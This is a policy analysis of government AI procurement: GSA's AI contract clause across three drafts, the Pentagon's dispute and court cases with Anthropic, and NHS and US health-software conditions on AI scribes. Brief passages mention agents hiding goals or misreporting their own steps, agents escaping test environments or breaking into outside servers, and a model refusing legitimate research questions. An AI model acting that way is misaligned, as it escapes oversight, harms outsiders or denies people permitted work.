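GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the full text of the March draft. Mondaq (2026) and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) compare the June draft with the final text. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) covers the changes between March and June.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
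|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any AI capability | Contracts in which a language model would process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Ban removed, risk-based screening instead | Maximise use of US systems, disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the principles | Duty to ensure neutrality, ban on adding partisan bias | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
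| Suspension of use | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

By the end, every row except suspension had moved in the suppliers' favour.

The narrower scope matters most for agents that contractors use themselves. The March draft would have required suppliers to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract. The final clause generally leaves out a contractor's internal and "performance-support" systems, even if they incidentally process government data. If a software company uses a coding agent to write a benefits system, the agency is buying the software, so the agent would probably fall outside the clause unless the contracting officer brought it in. Yet the agent may be able to do more damage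 than a chatbot the agency bought for its staff.

The March draft prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity developed or controlled. This would have excluded Scientist AI, at least in the form being developed by LawZero, which is based in Montréal. Under the final clause, a Canadian system would be eligible but at a disadvantage. It might do better if LawZero published its architecture, weights, code and data, because a main contractor doesn't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to a "fully open" model. A model that publishes only its weights doesn't get this exemption.

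Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requirements. If a developer changed its main product to meet a condition set by the Canadian government, its American resellers would have to report the change to the US government. A developer might hesitate to accept one government's condition if it expected another to hold the change against it, even though disclosure isn't a penalty.

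### The right to use a system, and to reuse the work

The March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of its supplier's discretionary policies. GSA wrote the draft during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over much the same wording.

A supplier of non-agentic AI might want its licence to forbid customers from building an agent around its answering system. The March licence overrode the supplier's own terms and included the right to connect the system to government software for any lawful purpose, so an agency could have built the agent anyway.

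The June draft narrowed the licence and dropped the rule on refusals, as Pullin and colleagues describe. But the final clause still takes precedence over the supplier's policies and terms of service where they conflict. A supplier that wanted to bind a federal customer to a no-agents term would probably have to negotiate it into the contract and make sure nothing in the clause contradicted it.

A less noticed part of the March draft would have blocked one way that technology developed for the government reaches private customers. Anything a supplier developed specifically for the government, including a fine-tuned model, would have become the government's property, and the supplier would have needed written permission to use it for anyone else. In the 1960s, by contrast, chip makers were free to draw on their military work when they designed commercial circuits. If an AI developer had worked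 out how to make a model give accurate probabilities while working under the March terms, it might have had to leave that feature out of its main product.

The final clause is more generous to suppliers. Mondaq reports that they keep materials they developed for use across many customers, even if they enhance them during the contract, as well as "general capability gains" that don't derive from government data. But the government still owns custom work, so a supplier that built a guardrail to one agency's order might not be free to resell it. An agency that wants to start a private market for guardrails would do better to let the supplier own the guardrail and license it from them.

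### From neutrality to reasonable efforts

The March draft set out two principles. The first required the AI to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second required it to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas", and the draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. The supplier had to make commercial efforts to follow both.

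In June GSA made this part stricter. It required suppliers to ensure that the model was truthful and neutral, and it listed ways they must not introduce partisan bias, including through training data, fine-tuning and a developer's standing instructions to the model.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that the government, as the user, shares responsibility for a model's answers. These objections have some merit, because an agency that loads its own documents into a system and writes its own instructions strongly influences what the system produces.

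The principles' vagueness troubled civil liberties groups as well as the companies that had to comply, because the groups feared political misuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other organisations signed a joint letter that named the requirements as a main concern. Corynne McSherry, the foundation's legal director, told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers.

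GSA's final text drops the neutrality principle. Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, saw the change as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Suppliers must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, and the government can still test models for ideological content. The executive order also remains in force, so agencies must find a way to satisfy it.

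The final clause keeps one phrase from March, which requires the system to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This is also a property of Scientist AI. It is unclear from the final wording whether the requirement is a firm duty or only something the supplier must make reasonable efforts to achieve. Either way, the clause sets no measure for it. A chatbot that ends every difficult answer by saying that the evidence is mixed could arguably comply, whereas Scientist AI would have to report how probable each answer is.

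The clause reserves the government's right to run automated tests for truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so a health agency could check, without a new rule, whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is correct. The March draft would have made such a test easier. It required suppliers to provide the tools to run government benchmarks on the live system, and it let the government keep the questions secret, which would have stopped suppliers from training a model to pass.

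### What the clause asks of an agent

The final clause expressly covers agentic systems, along with chatbots and writing assistants, but most of its requirements concern data. GSA changed the title from "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" in March to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" in June. The March text did not limit which tools an agent could use or how long it could run, and it did not specify which actions needed a person's approval. MeriTalk and the law firms report no such provisions in the final text.

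The final clause requires "commercially reasonable means" for people to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did. A system that reasons, retrieves documents or takes actions while producing an answer must also provide a summary of the steps it records, both on screen and through a connection that the agency's software can read. The supplier doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

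This is a fairly weak requirement for auditable AI, because a system that records few steps has few to summarise. The March draft set a minimum, which included the system's decision points, the reason for each choice of model, and links to the sources it used. If the agent writes the summary itself, an inspector would also be relying on the system to report accurately on itself. Anyone who worries, as Bengio does, that a capable agent might hide its goals would want the raw log.

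The government's claim to that log also became weaker. In March, "Data Outputs" included logs, and the government owned all data outputs. The final definition excludes logs and metadata, according to Mondaq. Suppliers had good commercial reasons to want the change, since logs can reveal how their products work. But the change probably means an agency gets a summary and an audit trail of recorded steps, while the supplier owns the full record. An agency buying an agent could still ask for the full log in its own contract.

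Reporting duties have a similar gap. A supplier must report a security incident within 72 hours if it affects the model and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If an agent deleted an agency's files, the supplier would clearly have to report it. If the agent instead broke into another company's server and left the agency's data alone, the supplier might not have to report it under this provision, even though people worry about loss of control mainly because it could harm outsiders.

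Suppliers must also tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its answers more biased or less accurate, or degrades its performance. This duty is largely unchanged from the March draft. It could be useful, because a developer can change the model behind a service without the customer noticing. But the agency may hear about the change only after it has happened, and the clause doesn't entitle it to get the old model back. The wording also doesn't clearly cover an increase in autonomy. If a developer gave an agent new tools or let it run for days instead of hours, it could argue that it had removed no constraint.

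The agency can respond to the notice by suspending use. Its new right to do so "at any time" means that an official worried about an agent no longer has to point to a performance problem first. This is the most valuable change GSA made for a buyer concerned about control, but the supplier can still sell the same agent to everyone else, and an agency that has built its work around the agent may be reluctant to stop using it.

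### Obligations that follow the data

A government contract for AI often involves the model's developer, a hosting company and the integrator that signs the contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes requirements in the June draft that would have applied to the entire supply chain, including developers who had no contract with the government.

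Nvidia told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA largely agreed. Under the final clause, the main contractor must pass the requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. It must use its "best efforts" to check those subcontractors, but it remains responsible for compliance. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the contractor may depend on the model's developer for information about changes and incidents that the contractor must report.

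Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data, since a company that never sees an agency's records can't leak them. It works badly for a condition on the type of model, because only the developer decides how to train it. Suppose an integrator downloads a model, runs it on its own computers and sells the service to an agency. The developer handles no government data, so the clause's requirements don't pass to it, and the integrator can't tell whether training gave the model goals. A non-agentic condition would have to apply to the developer even if it never handles government data. The contractor would need evidence from the developer before it could bid, and a developer with little government revenue might not bother to supply it.

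### Whether any developer changed its model

No developer appears to have announced a change to its main model because of the clause. Some changes may still come, because the clause took effect only in October 2026 and the executive order in July 2025, and a developer might have adjusted its training quietly. But the clause's text gives little reason to expect much change. The March draft expressly said that its ban on refusals did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. The final version bars suppliers from using government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly allows it, but that restriction doesn't require them to change a model they already sell. The final version also calls for reasonable efforts to train the model for accuracy, which any large developer would claim to be making already.

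In the earlier model of a supplier's choices, complying with the clause costs almost nothing in private sales, and a separate government version is cheap to make. Suppliers can provide data separation, deletion and audit trails in that version while everyone else keeps the ordinary product. The clause is a reasonable way to protect records, but it does little to change what developers build.

The public comments had a much clearer effect, though their influence is hard to separate from GSA's own rethinking. GSA received more than 75 in the summer round. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade association, had already welcomed the narrower licence and the softer rules on foreign ownership in the June draft. The final clause then moved toward several remaining requests. Its definition of protected information about government use closely resembles a three-part test that Tillipman had proposed in July.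 It also replaced the duty to ensure neutrality with a duty to make reasonable efforts, much as BSA had asked.

GSA did not grant every request. PSC wanted a phased timetable, but GSA allowed only three weeks between issuing the clause and requiring it. Suppliers still have to accept that the clause overrides their commercial terms. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still saw parts that "could hamper technology companies from participating" in government work.

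That warning was a collective threat to refuse. Applying one condition to all its suppliers should have strengthened GSA's position, but GSA still gave up the part of the condition that it couldn't define. It kept the requirement that the clause take precedence over suppliers' terms, which is easy to write down. A demand for AI "without goals" would probably be weakened to a requirement for reasonable efforts, as the neutrality principle was, unless the buyer could attach a test to it before the first round of comments.

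### Purchase rules, use rules and advice

The GSA clause is a purchase rule, which sets out what suppliers must provide. A use rule governs what public employees may do with a system, wherever it came from. GSA's own use rule, in the regulations that accompany Koses's memo, requires its chief information officer to approve any use of AI at the agency. Advice becomes binding only when someone turns it into a rule. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology began as voluntary guidance, but the final clause uses its list of tasks to determine which subcontractors the requirements apply to.

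Purchase rules alone may not cover every agent that government employees use. *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* (Green and Hahm, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the federal government had active arrangements or pilot programmes with the leading language-model companies and was adopting agents about as fast as private firms, though it was unclear how existing oversight applied. Employees may also start using agents without a contract, just as the city employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues could sign up for free tools without telling anyone. A purchase rule would not cover an employee who installed a free agent on an office computer, but an approval rule would, at least on paper.

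However, a use rule puts no direct requirement on the developer. If an agency banned its staff from running agents with access to personal records, a supplier could sell it the same product with that access switched off. The two kinds of rule would have more effect together. An agency could require approval for every agent and grant it only if an independent guardrail checks the agent's actions. Each office that wanted an agent would then also have to buy a guardrail.

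## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the demand for any lawful use

In January 2026 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the largest federal buyer of AI, made it a condition of purchase that suppliers allow any lawful use of their AI. Anthropic wouldn't give up two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the department tried to cut the company off from defence contracts and from the department's other contractors. The condition pushes in the opposite direction from one favouring bounded or non-agentic AI, but the dispute is a good test of how much pressure a government can put on a leading developer.

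### Four prototype contracts

The dispute grew out of contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of records that the news site obtained about these deals by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting", so the deals were closer to research contracts than to licences for a finished product.

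Each company would brief the department on how its models performed and what later ones might be able to do. In return, the department could share test data and briefings on its missions to inform the companies' development work. All four contracts describe the aim as "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. On paper, this let the department influence design in a way that a buyer of standard licences can't. It isn't clear from the records whether any of this refinement reached the products that everyone else uses.

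Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies had claimed firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. That phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, since it could cover a supply drone or software that repairs a network. She has a better case for doubting the limits themselves, because outsiders can't check them. The government blacked out the descriptions of everything it later added to the contracts.

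The department also wanted agents. Google said its contract would help spread "agentic AI across enterprise systems". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy whose priority projects included an "Agent Network" for battle management and another to put agents into office work.

### Two limits and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

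In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth's strategy ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

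Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract wording. The department soon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

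### One dispute in two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and one of the designations on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

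The final rulings also went in opposite directions. The table draws on Lin's order and on two law-firm summaries of the appeal, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August, Judge Lin | 25 September, two judges to one |
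| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Missing advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless error |
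| Result | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation stands |

The department can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and have its contractors remove Claude from that work. The government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott remain blocked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that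 the company was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Neither case challenged the purchase condition itself. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March injunction had not required it to use Claude. A government that wanted bounded or non-agentic AI could presumably refuse to buy anything else on the same basis. Its legal position would be weaker if it also barred its contractors from dealing with developers of agents, or excluded a developer for criticising the policy.

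### Who decides how the military uses a model

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a software supplier, answers for military decisions. Commanders need to know that a tool will work in every lawful operation, and a limit that looks clear in a contract can be hard to apply during an operation. If a person launches a swarm of drones but doesn't choose each target, the Pentagon and the supplier might disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the general case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of a critical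 system keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic argued that the maker of a system knows best where it fails. It said current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits were based on the company's understanding of how its models behaved, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

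The reliability argument supports the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But his main objections were that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights and that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. A more reliable model would strengthen those objections. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should decide what the law allows, but in the meantime Anthropic doesn't have to sell its product for a use it thinks is wrong.

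Even the weapons limit was more than a technical warning. Anthropic could have published its test results, advised against autonomous weapons and left the decision to the department, much as a tyre maker rates a tyre for 120 kilometres an hour without forbidding the police to drive faster in an emergency. It prohibited that use instead, presumably because it doubted a warning would be enough and because other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake.

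The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. If both are right, the dispute was mostly about who would decide future cases. Michael has since said that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would matter far more to the military, but the court record shows only two limits in dispute by early 2026.

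### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. They restricted how the department could use Claude but did not change the model's capabilities. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the department used the model. Neither side proposed a version of Claude that was unable to select targets, and Claude could still act as an agent when given tools.

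The department nevertheless already had a special version, because Anthropic had supplied national-security users with dedicated models called Claude Gov since March 2025. The commercial product has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The earlier model of a supplier's choices predicts a separate government version like this, and Anthropic built it for customers that probably provided at most about 1% of its revenue. However, Claude Gov involved loosening the commercial safeguards, whereas a version without goals would need far more work.

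The D.C. Circuit's ruling made the model's design an issue in the dispute again. Anthropic can't alter a model once the department has installed it, and the government had dropped its claim that it could. The majority still found a risk, because the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations. Among other evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, presumably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

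This reasoning could cause trouble for a company that sells guardrails, because guardrails are designed to block some requests. If an agency depended on a guardrail and the supplier set its blocking rules, the agency could argue that the supplier might disrupt its work. The supplier could reduce this risk by letting the agency set the threshold. A system that only answers questions, such as Scientist AI, seems less exposed because it would not be withholding an ability the agency had paid for. But under an "any lawful use" term, as under GSA's March draft, the Pentagon could still build an agent around it.

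A government with the opposite aim might also use the ruling. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may introduce "unwanted functionality" into a system, and the majority read it as not requiring intent to harm. An agency could argue that a developer whose agents keep escaping their test environments poses this risk. No agency seems to have tried that argument, and the full court may still narrow the ruling.

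### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The department had set its own design conditions for autonomous weapons long before the dispute. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive did not ban such weapons, but it required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not rule out a weapon that nobody supervises from moment to moment.

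Some requirements were more specific. The weapon had to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's intent, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. It also had to pass realistic tests. Senior officials had to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary could waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

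The directive is in effect a purchase condition for bounded AI, and it came from a military customer that wanted the weapons to work. It differs from Anthropic's limit in two ways. Anthropic ruled out a use altogether until models improved, while the directive allows it once a particular weapon has passed testing and review. The department can also waive, rewrite or cancel its own directive without asking Congress, and a supplier with an "any lawful use" contract would have no say in that.

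The directive also excluded autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Its reviews would therefore not have covered a language-model agent that broke into computer networks, or one that planned a supply route. The July 2025 contracts included cybersecurity among their areas of work, and agents that break into networks are already causing trouble outside the military.

### What the other developers accepted

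The department quickly reached follow-on agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI's came within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits are similar to Anthropic's, and the third is an addition.

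It is hard to tell why the department accepted them from one company and not the other. The wording may defer to existing law or leave the final decision with the military. An amendment dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety arrangements with the department were "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the day his company lost the department's business. None of the Google or xAI documents The Intercept received has an oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

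Two of the documents on OpenAI show the department asking the company to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term. The term would have gone further than "any lawful use", because OpenAI might have had to retrain a model to comply. It would probably have retrained a version for the department, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

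### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic's run rate was about $14 billion in February 2026, just before the exclusion, according to Particle News. It reached $47 billion by late spring and $81 billion by the end of October. Reported revenue shows the same pattern. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives the second-quarter figure and the half-year total, and the first-quarter figure is the difference between them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure.

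| Quarter of 2026 | Main events | Revenue, $ billion | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Ban on 27 February, injunction on 26 March | 4.7 | – |
| April–June | Appeals court refuses to suspend the second designation | 11.6 | +145% |
| July–September | Anthropic wins in California, loses in Washington | 16.8 | +45% |

Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to stronger competition and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models.

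These figures don't show what a full exclusion would have done, because the widest measures lasted only 27 days before Lin blocked them. Anthropic's forecast that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 assumed that the whole exclusion would stand and that the company could no longer do business with federal agencies or defence contractors. Some customers left. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

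The department's own purchases gave it little leverage, because Anthropic expected only about $150 million a year in revenue from defence contracts. The pressure came from the threat to Anthropic's other sales, and the injunction largely removed that threat.

The department was also slow to stop using Anthropic's models. In June, according to Fortune (2026), it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off them and would no longer depend on a single AI provider. After Hegseth's ban, the military had reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. In April, while the department was defending its designation in court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. Officials' demand for its products gave Anthropic some protection.

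Anthropic refused the condition, although the earlier model would have predicted that it would accept. Deleting two sentences from the military's terms would have cost almost nothing and left the commercial product alone, so *F*, the cost of a separate government version, was close to zero. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's position was that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The model counts only revenue, but a company may also refuse because its founders object, or because it fears losing staff and customers who would object to even a separate military version. A developer might similarly resist a demand for non-agentic AI if its founders believed that agents would do a great deal of good.

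The department could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the department could choose from many vendors that had never raised such concerns, and within days the department was signing with them. A government that required non-agentic design would have no comparable suppliers until LawZero or someone else had a system to sell.

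## Health services buying AI scribes and decision tools

Health services have more reason to want limits on AI than the Pentagon, which wanted its suppliers to remove them, because a wrong sentence in a patient's notes can lead to the wrong treatment, and the hospital may have to pay for the mistake. NHS England, the body that leads England's public health service, has set conditions for AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes. In the United States, a federal rule required sellers of health-record software to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supplied with it, but the government is about to drop this requirement. Both sets of conditions come closer to requiring bounded, auditable AI than anything the Pentagon or GSA has written, but neither limits how a developer trains the underlying general model.

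### What English hospitals must check

A scribe turns speech into a transcript, and a language model then turns the transcript into a summary, a referral letter or an entry in the patient's record. According to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), this could save clinicians two or three minutes per consultation.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the supplier to register its product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as a medical device of at least class 1, the lowest-risk class. The supplier must also pass the health service's standard assessment for digital products and produce a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe. The hospital or practice must write a safety case for its own use of the product, along with a log of hazards and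 a plan for monitoring them. These duties also apply during pilots, which can last at most four months.

The buyer must assess the privacy risks before it starts using a scribe, and the supplier must meet NHS security standards. Patients don't have to give explicit consent when a scribe is used for their own care, but the service must be open about using one, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). NHS England tells providers to explain the recording beforehand and give patients the chance to object.

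Finally, a clinician must review and approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it. This is the condition most likely to weaken with use. If a scribe makes a serious error in one note out of 200, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would encounter one about every seven working days, and might well have stopped reading closely by then. Careful reading also uses up some of the two or three minutes saved. NHS England lists overreliance among the risks and tells buyers to audit notes and collect their own performance data, separately from the manufacturer's. It also asks them to check that the product works for patients with different accents.

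### From summarising to diagnosing

How heavily the MHRA regulates a scribe depends on what the product does with the transcript. The guidance draws the lines roughly like this:

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Transcript that a clinician can easily check | Probably not a medical device |
| Summary written by generative AI | Probably a medical device |
| Clinical codes, letters or records that inform decisions, or comments on the consultation | May make the product a medical device |
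| Diagnosis, prognosis, triage or treatment recommendations | Medical device, and the maker should seek approval for the function |

The first two rows show why a simple dictation tool can fall outside the device rules that apply to a scribe. According to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, the MHRA regards an AI transcriber as a medical device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose.

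The guidance doesn't specify which class a diagnosing scribe would fall into, but riskier devices face stricter regulation. In the UK, the maker of an ordinary class 1 device declares that it complies, while an outside body must assess devices in higher classes. A supplier that adds a list of possible diagnoses to its summaries may therefore have to pay for an independent assessment instead of declaring compliance itself.

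A supplier can't always keep a scribe from acting as a decision tool, because its language model may produce a diagnosis that nobody asked for. A user can also ask for feedback on the consultation by typing an instruction such as "list anything I missed". NHS England requires suppliers to build in safeguards against this and suggests restrictive output formats. A form with fields for symptoms, examination and agreed plan leaves less room for a suggested diagnosis than a blank page, though the model could still write "possible pneumonia" in the symptoms field.

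Suppliers have an obvious incentive to remove functions to stay in the lowest class, but it is hard to tell from outside whether any have. The public list of approved suppliers gives only their names, and NHS bodies have to ask a central team for the evidence behind each one. A company that also sells abroad could instead switch off diagnosis only for its English customers, which would create another separate government version.

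Demand for more functions pushes the other way. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice inviting companies to join the registry, names suggested clinical codes and the identification of referrals among the functions a scribe may offer. NHS England expects the range of functions to grow. It wants a tool that does more than summarise, and each addition could bring the product closer to the bottom row of the table.

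### A list based on suppliers' declarations

NHS England's registry of self-certified AI scribe suppliers opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 companies. By 8 October it had 30, including Microsoft, according to its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026). An applicant sends in its certificates, prices, evidence of benefit in the NHS, and a video of up to three minutes for each function. A central team checks that the application is complete, normally within two weeks.

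Blacker's evaluation for an A1 rating under the Orange Book took five years. The registry is much faster, mainly because NHS England doesn't test the products. It doesn't endorse them either, and local bodies remain responsible for deciding whether a product is safe and for buying it. The guidance tells those bodies to check a product's device status independently rather than rely on the supplier's self-declaration. A small practice may not have anyone who can do that, and will probably treat a listing as approval.

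Even so, the registry solves part of the problem that American cities face when each buys alone. The NHS has not pooled its contracts, but its common requirements mean that every supplier has to answer the same questions. A company that leaves them unanswered would presumably struggle to sell scribes to the NHS.

### Medicare payments and certified software

The US government has a stronger lever over health software, even though it doesn't buy most of that software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records, which is voluntary for developers. But hospitals and clinicians who treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, need certified software to take part in a programme that raises their payments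 and protects them from cuts (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

In the earlier model of a supplier's choices, *G* was what the government would spend with the supplier. Here *G* also includes what nearly every American hospital spends on record software. Suppose a vendor earns a hypothetical $1 billion a year from US hospitals and clinics. If it refused to meet the certification rules, most of that revenue would be at risk, even if the government paid the vendor nothing directly. The small size of the department's own AI contracts doesn't reflect this influence.

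ONC used it for AI in a 2024 rule known as HTI-1. From 1 January 2025, a new criterion on decision support became part of the basic definition of a certified record system, as ONC (2023) had announced. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what it required. If the software offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis or a score for the risk that a patient will be readmitted, the developer had to make 31 facts about it available to users. They covered:

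- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how anyone had validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

The developer also had to apply risk management to the tool. A children's hospital could use this information to discover, for example, that a sepsis alert had been trained only on data from adults.

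According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a record vendor that supplied another company's predictive tool as part of its certified product still had to provide the facts, so it had to get them from the tool's maker or leave the tool out. This was a better way of reaching the original developer than GSA's clause, whose obligations follow the data. A hospital that bought a tool directly from its maker would presumably have had to ask for the facts itself.

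HTI-1 set no minimum performance, so a vendor could sell a poor tool if it described the tool accurately. It also had vendors disclose what data a tool had learned from, without restricting the training. The NHS notice has suppliers describe their model's accuracy, control, boundaries and bias, but doesn't mention training.

### Why the disclosures are ending

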